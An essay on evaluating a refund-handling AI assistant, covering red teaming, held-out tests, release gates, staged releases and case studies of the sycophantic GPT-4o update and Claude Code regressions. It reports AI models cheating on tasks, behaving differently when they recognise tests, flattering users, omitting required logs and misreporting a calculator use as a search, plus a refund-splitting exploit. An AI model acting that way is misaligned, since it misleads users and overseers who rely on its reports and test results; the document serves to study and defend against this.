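Red teaming works best when a shop has decided what its AI assistant is allowed to do but can still change those permissions. If testers start earlier, they may waste time attacking permissions that the shop later drops, although anyone can look for loopholes in the written rules at any stage. If they start later, the shop may have already advertised instant refunds by the time they find that its $100 refund limit should apply to each order rather than each payment.

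User trials should come before the shop finalizes the interface, but they can also show that it needs to redo earlier work. If half the participants ask for an exchange, which the assistant can't offer, the shop needs new rules and new scenarios.

### Passing findings between methods

A regression suite is a set of scenarios that the product already passes. The team reruns it after each change to catch anything that has broken. Many of its scenarios can come from other methods. When the red team gets $180 for a coffee machine by asking for $90 twice, the shop can turn the attack into a scenario:

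1. Save the transcript and find the shortest version of the conversation that still works.
2. Record the starting state: a $180 order with one $90 refund already paid.
3. Set the condition for success: no further payment without an employee's approval.
4. Run the scenario on the unrepaired assistant and confirm that it fails.
5. Repair the assistant and run the scenario several more times.
6. Add a matching scenario in which an honest customer returns two $40 mugs and should get both refunds.

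The fourth step is easy to skip, but a scenario that the faulty assistant passes doesn't test for the fault. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends the same order for customer complaints. Developers first recreate the complaint from its transcript as a failing test, then fix the agent until the test passes.

Findings can also improve the graders. Red Hat keeps conversations in which its assistant made known mistakes, such as opening a support ticket without asking the user to confirm. Whenever the team changes a grader, it checks that the grader still catches these mistakes. One small model used as a grader missed four or five of them, while a larger one caught them all but sometimes marked good conversations as failures. If someone notices a mistake that the graders missed, the team adds that conversation to the set.

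*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) extends this idea to expert knowledge in general. Experts write the test material once: background on the field, traps for the agent, scoring instructions, rules for checking the transcript, and a plan for when the test breaks. A program then applies this material to every new version of the agent. For the refund assistant, an experienced employee might contribute a trap ("the customer says your colleague already approved this") and a rule ("every refund over $100 needs an approval record").

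Bousetouane ran 470 trials of 50 turns each on agents for coding, financial advice and medical triage. In one financial test, the agent was supposed to log each substantive discussion. It did so 10 times in 40, and a reader of its replies would not have noticed the omissions.

Writing the material takes time, so the approach pays off only after enough runs:

break-even runs = C / (h − e − r·f)

C is the staff time needed to write the material, h the time people spend reviewing one run, and e the staff time for one automated run. People still have to check a share r of the automated runs, and each check takes time f. Suppose the material takes 36 hours to write, reviewing a run takes two hours, an automated run takes 0.1 hours of staff time, and one run in ten needs an hour's check. The break-even point is then 36 / (2 − 0.1 − 0.1), or 20 runs. The formula leaves out time spent updating the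 material. If that took the experts another 0.6 hours per run, the shop would need 30 runs to break even.

Bousetouane works for the company that makes the testing program. He didn't run it without the experts' material, so the trials don't show how much that material helped, and he didn't check the scores against experts' judgement. The smallest grading model gave a median score of 7.76 out of 10 and the largest gave 6.27, which suggests that small models grade leniently. Checks for a missing tool call are more trustworthy because they depend on the transcript rather than a model's rating.

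### Should the tests come first?

Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before the product has it. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about unusual cases, and writing a test makes them resolve the disagreement. Teams can easily turn requirements into tests early in a project, but later they may have to infer the requirements from a live system.

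Red Hat and Airbnb use the same name for their approaches. Red Hat tested its assistant through a simple text interface before connecting it to Slack and email. The company also advises teams to agree early on what is good enough. Girme and colleagues say the practice makes people state what they mean by "good". One of van der Maden's interviewees held a meeting about quality and found that the designers and product managers were discussing users' experience while the AI engineers were discussing something else.

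In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no". They argue that language models can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict, so a team that writes its graders first will waste effort on measures that hardly affect quality. They prefer to read outputs first, then write graders for the errors they find.

An earlier experiment by Shankar and colleagues partly supports both sides. Two of the nine practitioners who built graders for a tweet-reading model looked at outputs before choosing their criteria, and one of the two found rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who chose criteria before looking at outputs said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. But eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well a model's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and most of them saw the suggestions before grading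 anything. Teams can apparently foresee many but not all of their criteria, at least on a task this simple.

In practice, the two sides agree on a lot. Husain and Shankar make an exception for known constraints, such as never mentioning competitors. Anthropic suggests drawing the first tests from real failures. Girme and colleagues set goals and release conditions at the start, but read about 100 outputs before building graders. Husain says the most successful teams he has worked with build their testing infrastructure before committing to features. Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* lists "Evals are the new PRDs" among the highlights of an interview with Husain and Shankar. (A PRD is a product requirements document.)

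The shop can resolve much of the remaining dispute by separating its fixed rules from matters of judgement. It can write scenarios and code checks for the 30-day and $100 limits before the assistant exists, but it should read some real outputs before deciding how to grade clarity or tone.

### Tuning to one's own tests

A team that keeps adjusting a product until it passes the same tests may end up with one that does well only on those tests. Red Hat, for example, thought a small model could run its assistant from one long prompt. Automated tests later showed that the team had fitted the prompt to a few conversations it had been trying by hand.

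The usual remedy is a held-out set, which consists of tests that the developers don't see while they work. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, used hidden tests on four kinds of agent, including one for customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a specification into tests, and a separate copy of the same model rewrote the agent's instructions until the agent passed the visible ones. Rehan then changed the requirements and repeated the process, with three runs per agent each time:

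| | Original requirements | Changed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every visible test | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Hidden tests passed in those runs | 97.3% | 77.7% |
| Hidden tests passed by the customer-service agent | 97.6% | 62.5% |

After the change, the customer-service agent passed every visible test but failed more than a third of the hidden ones. That figure comes from only two runs, and a model wrote the hidden tests, so some may have been faulty. The agents passed 97.2% of the hidden tests for behaviour that should have stayed the same, so the new requirements probably caused most of the failures.

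The shop could give its developers 40 scenarios and have a colleague keep another 20 for use before each release. The held-out scenarios should include new situations as well as reworded versions of familiar ones, and should also draw on sources other than the specification, such as old complaints. Rehan derived both sets of tests from the same specification, so neither could reveal a rule missing from that specification. Once the developers have seen a held-out scenario and fixed the failure it exposed, the colleague has to replace that scenario.

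Rehan also evaluated the tests by having a model damage the agents' instructions, for example by letting an agent skip identity checks. The visible tests caught nearly all the damaged versions, but in one run they missed an agent that made up numbers. The shop can similarly delete the instruction about employee approval and confirm that its test suite fails.

### Speed, breadth and stability

Simulated users are fast but less realistic than people, so it makes sense to compare many versions by simulation and try only the best one or two with people. If people do worse with the version that did best in simulation, the shop should correct its simulated users before relying on them again.

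The shop must also choose between testing many scenarios once and repeating a few. With 200 trials, it can run 200 scenarios once or 20 scenarios ten times each. If the assistant fails a scenario 20% of the time, one trial has a 20% chance of catching the failure and ten trials have an 89% chance. But repeating 20 scenarios leaves the other 180 untested. Early in design, when the shop knows little about how the assistant fails, testing more scenarios is probably more useful. Before release, the shop should repeat the scenarios where a failure could cost the most money.

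Tests need to stay the same for comparisons to be fair, but the product keeps changing. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days, the scenario that requires a refusal on day 31 becomes wrong. After correcting the scenario, the shop should also run it on the previous version of the assistant, so that it compares both versions on the same test.

Old tests can also become too easy. Anthropic advises teams to start with some tasks that the product usually fails, and to move them into the regression suite once the product passes them reliably. The team then needs harder tasks to measure further progress. Qodo, which makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests covered only single attempts at coding tasks and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work.

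### Release gates and overrides

A release gate is a result, set in advance, that a version must reach before it ships. Developers can apply the same idea to every change. Anthropic gives the example of a coding agent that works on an insurer's software. Someone shortens the agent's instructions and deletes a line about what it may write to the logs. The agent then logs a customer's name and phone number. A general privacy check misses them because they are in a free-text field, but a test for this fault fails and blocks the change.

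Rehan proposes two gates but didn't test either. An ordinary scenario must pass at least nine of ten trials, and a high-risk one must pass all 50. The chance of getting through each gate depends on the product's true success rate:

| True success rate | At least 9 of 10 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 91% | 8% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 61% |

The first gate lets a rather poor product through more than a third of the time. If the team may try again after a failure, the chance of passing rises to 61%. The second gate is much stricter, but about four times out of ten it blocks a product that succeeds 99% of the time. The shop should therefore decide beforehand how many attempts to allow, and use the strict gate only where a failure would be expensive.

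Someone must also have the authority to make exceptions. In Anthropic's example, the team that owns a change approves it. Girme and colleagues want a named person to settle disputes about what counts as good behaviour. Neither arrangement fully prevents a team from making exceptions to meet its deadline. The shop could let the product manager override a gate for tone or length, but let only the head of finance, who isn't responsible for the launch date, override one for payments. It might allow no overrides for leaks of customers' addresses.

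Each override should have a written reason, an expiry date and a limit, such as releasing the version to only a few customers. If the test is wrong, someone other than the developer whose change failed should confirm this, correct the test and run it again. Frequent overrides suggest that the gate is too strict or the schedule too tight.

### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose the shop has 100 staff hours for testing. It could build a low-risk assistant that only explains the return policy, or a high-risk one that also looks up orders and pays refunds. A reasonable division might be:

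| Work | Explains the policy | Pays refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running scenarios | 25 | 20 |
| Expert review | 35 | 15 |
| Multi-turn tests | 10 | 10 |
| Recovery tests | 5 | 15 |
| Red teaming and retests | 5 | 20 |
| User trials | 15 | 15 |
| Reserve | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

The first assistant can do harm only through what it tells customers, so an expert's reading time is especially valuable. Code can check many of the second assistant's results, but a mistake or an attack can cost money directly. For the second assistant, the shop therefore moves 25 hours from scenarios and expert review to red teaming and recovery. It keeps the user trials for both because a customer who wrongly believes her claim is too late loses money with either assistant.

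These numbers are guesses, and the shop should revise them as results come in. If every batch of transcripts shows a new kind of failure while the red team finds nothing, the reserve should go to expert review. A product with more serious risks than refunds would need a larger budget and a different split.

Willison (2025) quotes Husain's estimate that evaluation and error analysis took 60–80% of development time in the projects he and Shankar worked on. Clients hire them for their expertise in evaluation, so their projects may need more evaluation than most.

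### Does early testing improve products?

Rehan's experiment comes closest to measuring the benefit. Before the model began revising them, the agents' instructions passed from 0% to 90% of the visible tests. After revision, 18 of the 24 runs passed every visible test, at a typical cost of $2 to $3 per version. This shows tests can guide improvements during design. But Rehan had no comparison group that wrote its tests later, so the experiment doesn't show that writing them first is better.

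Shankar and colleagues compared checks based on criteria people chose with checks a program chose. On a task of writing product descriptions, four checks based on people's criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks chosen by the program caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On a second task, which used medical transcripts, the two approaches caught equal shares of the bad outputs. The experiment did not measure the quality of any finished product.

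The rest of the evidence comes from practitioners. Anthropic says that teams with tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks. It also describes Bolt, an AI coding company that added tests only after its product was widely used and built its testing system in three months, so teams can still add tests late. Husain credits GitHub Copilot's early testing system with speeding up its development, and one of van der Maden's interviewees reported saving weeks by keeping test materials from earlier work. These people know their products well, but none of them could see how the same project would have gone on a different testing schedule.

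A fairer test would give several teams the same specification and the same number of hours. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to write tests before building anything and the other half to write tests after reading the first outputs. Other people would then judge the finished products with scenarios that neither group had seen.

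## What testing before launch misses

A product can pass every test its makers have written and still reach users with a serious fault. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of how this happened to them. Both companies had reputations to protect, but their accounts are unusually detailed.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

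OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and reinforcing the ones that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

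Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results, and the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The company decided to launch based on the good test results, despite the testers' vague doubts.

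The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, which had helped cause it. If a user likes being told that a bad business plan is brilliant, that counts as a success in the test. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident.

Scenario evaluation could have caught the model's sycophancy. A tester might present the same business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then check whether the model's verdict changes. A multi-turn test could have simulated a user growing steadily angrier at a friend. In practice, expert review came closest to catching the problem, and monitoring after the release, including user feedback, confirmed it.

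OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results look good, and that it would give some updates to volunteers first. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Giving testers' doubts more weight is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its experts feel uneasy about releases that turn out fine. If this is common, a rule that any doubt blocks a launch would block many good releases. It would be more useful to ask the doubtful tester for a few conversations that felt wrong, turn them into scenarios, and run those on the old and new versions.

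### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | March 4 | April 7 | The tool seemed less intelligent |
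| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, to make them cheaper to resume | March 26 | April 10 | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep replies short | April 16 | April 20 | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic's tests did show that the first change made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. The company thought users would accept this tradeoff, but many didn't. Most people stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Testing the model alone couldn't reveal whether users would prefer better results or shorter waits, but a user trial on real programming work might have.

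The second change was meant to clear the tool's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the tool kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

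A multi-turn test with a pause in it could have exposed this bug. The tester would ask the tool to edit some code, then move the clock forward by 61 minutes and continue for several turns, checking whether the tool could still give the reasons for its edits. Some versions hid the fault, so the test would also have needed the right build and settings. A better code reviewer might also have caught the bug. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the other code it depended on, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

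The third fault was a gap in scenario evaluation. The new instruction limited the tool to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final reply. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models.

Anthropic credits users with making the fixes possible, especially those who sent specific examples that engineers could reproduce. But it started looking into complaints in early March and didn't resolve all the problems until April 20. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and at first the complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones.

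The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the tool less capable.

### Why the tests fall short

People keep finding uses for a product that its testers didn't think of. OpenAI says that by 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. The invented refund assistant could have a similar problem in January, when many people asking for refunds didn't buy the item and don't have the order number.

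The rate of bad behaviour can change even when the model doesn't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes in how people used ChatGPT may explain some of this, but OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during that time.

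The servers a product runs on can also change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier episode, in August and September 2025, when server faults degraded Claude's answers. One fault sent requests to the wrong type of server. It first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, then a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

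A product built on Claude could have gotten worse even if the company that built it hadn't changed its own code. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the final results still looked acceptable. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems. The shop could do the same on a small scale by running its regression suite every night, even when it hasn't changed anything.

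Other failures are too rare to turn up in a test. Suppose a product fails in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who run 500 trials have only about a 5% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049). They would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance, and even then a grader would have to recognise it. With a million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day.

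### Models that recognise tests

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were tests. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unprompted, or change its behaviour if it does.

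Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore fail a test of something it would do properly in real use.

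*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line telling models the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. If the result holds up, a test that the newest model recognises could make it look far more honest than it is.

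Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Opus 5.5, found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its scores suggest. The criticism seems right, because a tester can't correct a score without knowing the direction of the error.

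For the refund assistant, the easiest precaution is to make the tests look real. A customer called Test User with order number 12345 makes it obvious that the conversation is a test, and so does a database that contains only kettles.

### Real requests, blocked actions

Testers can get some evidence from real conversations without exposing anyone to the new version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Graders count the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after launch, and the company later checks that forecast against a count from real use.

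The study used about 1.3 million conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, with identifying details removed. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of ten in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

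Replaying real conversations also largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests.

Some forecasts were badly wrong. GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search 21 times as often as Williams and colleagues had predicted. They blame most of the large errors on differences between the replay system and the live one. Engineers can probably reduce these differences. The method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better in only 11 of 20 categories than the assumption that nothing would change. The method is more useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is when a company most needs a warning.

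The new model must not act on live systems during a replay, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. Giving that model access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls made the imitation so realistic that a model trying to pick out the real run did little better than chance.

The shop could run a simpler test for a month, in which the assistant reads each real refund request and proposes a decision, while an employee handles the customer as usual and the assistant's payment tool does nothing. Someone then reads every case where the two disagree, keeping in mind that the employee may be wrong. The test doesn't affect customers, apart from some loss of privacy, but it also can't show how they would react to the assistant. OpenAI's replays have the same limit because they stop after one reply.

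### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, watches what happens and then expands the release. For the product with a million daily conversations, a 1% release would cover 10,000 a day. After three days, there would be a 95% chance that the one-in-10,000 failure had happened at least once. About three people would have encountered it by then, compared with about 300 in a full release.

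Releasing a change to a small group first works only if someone notices the problems. Anthropic released its changes this way in 2025 and still missed the server faults. OpenAI had already tried its sycophantic model on a few users and found the results reassuring.

If the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a month, a one-in-10,000 failure will happen about once every ten months, and the shop would learn almost nothing from releasing to 1% of customers. A small company therefore has to rely more on tests before launch and on limiting the damage a rare failure can do.

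A/B tests, which assign the versions at random, have the same problem. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new version cuts wrong refunds from 5% to 4%. It would need about 6,700 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and collecting them would take more than a year. The comparison also gives little evidence of why one version did better, so testers still have to read transcripts.

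User feedback can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but Anthropic warns that it is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Reviewing logs catches some of what feedback misses. OpenAI has used models to search millions of live conversations for faults, and found some that users didn't seem to have noticed. Users may also enjoy a sycophantic answer and so not report it.

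Privacy limits this work. Anthropic's rules restrict when engineers may read conversations that users haven't sent in as feedback, which slowed its investigation in 2025. The privacy seems worth the delay, but such limits mean a company can't count on finding every fault in its logs.

### Who pays for the errors

The main objection to live testing is that it makes users, rather than the company, deal with the consequences of errors. During the Claude Code episode, Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. These people were paying for a product and hadn't agreed to help find its faults. Anthropic later reset all subscribers' usage limits, but that couldn't restore any time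 they had lost.

Companies can fairly argue that no test before launch can replace live evidence for faults that depend on new uses, on millions of conversations or on what people do next. But live use also revealed faults that companies could have found in other ways. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, and a wider set of tests found the fault in Claude Code's system prompt once somebody ran it. The need for live evidence also doesn't justify hiding changes from users. A company can ask for volunteers, announce what has changed and make it easy to switch back, although volunteers may use the product differently from everyone else.

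How much to leave to live testing should depend on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. For the refund assistant, the division might look like this:

| Possible failure | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy greeting | Low | Yes | Compare versions with real customers |
| A $20 refund for the wrong item | Low | Often not, once the money arrives | Test first, then release to a few customers with a cap on total payments |
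| Refusing a valid $180 claim | High | Yes, if someone notices | Test first, then have an employee read every refusal during the early stages |
| Giving a customer's address to a stranger | High | No | Find it before launch, or make it impossible |

Restoring an old version doesn't undo the effects of the new one. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, but this couldn't reverse any decisions people had already made on the sycophantic version's advice.

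The shop can also use tests before launch to decide how large the first stage should be. If the assistant has passed 300 independent trials without a wrong payment, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, at least for requests like those in the tests. In a first stage of 200 refund requests, the shop should then expect no more than about two wrong payments. The assistant can pay at most $100 by itself, so the expected loss is under $200, which the shop can afford. Two leaked addresses would be much worse. The shop could run thousands more trials to reduce that risk, but the assistant doesn't need to see addresses to issue refunds, so removing its access to them would be cheaper.
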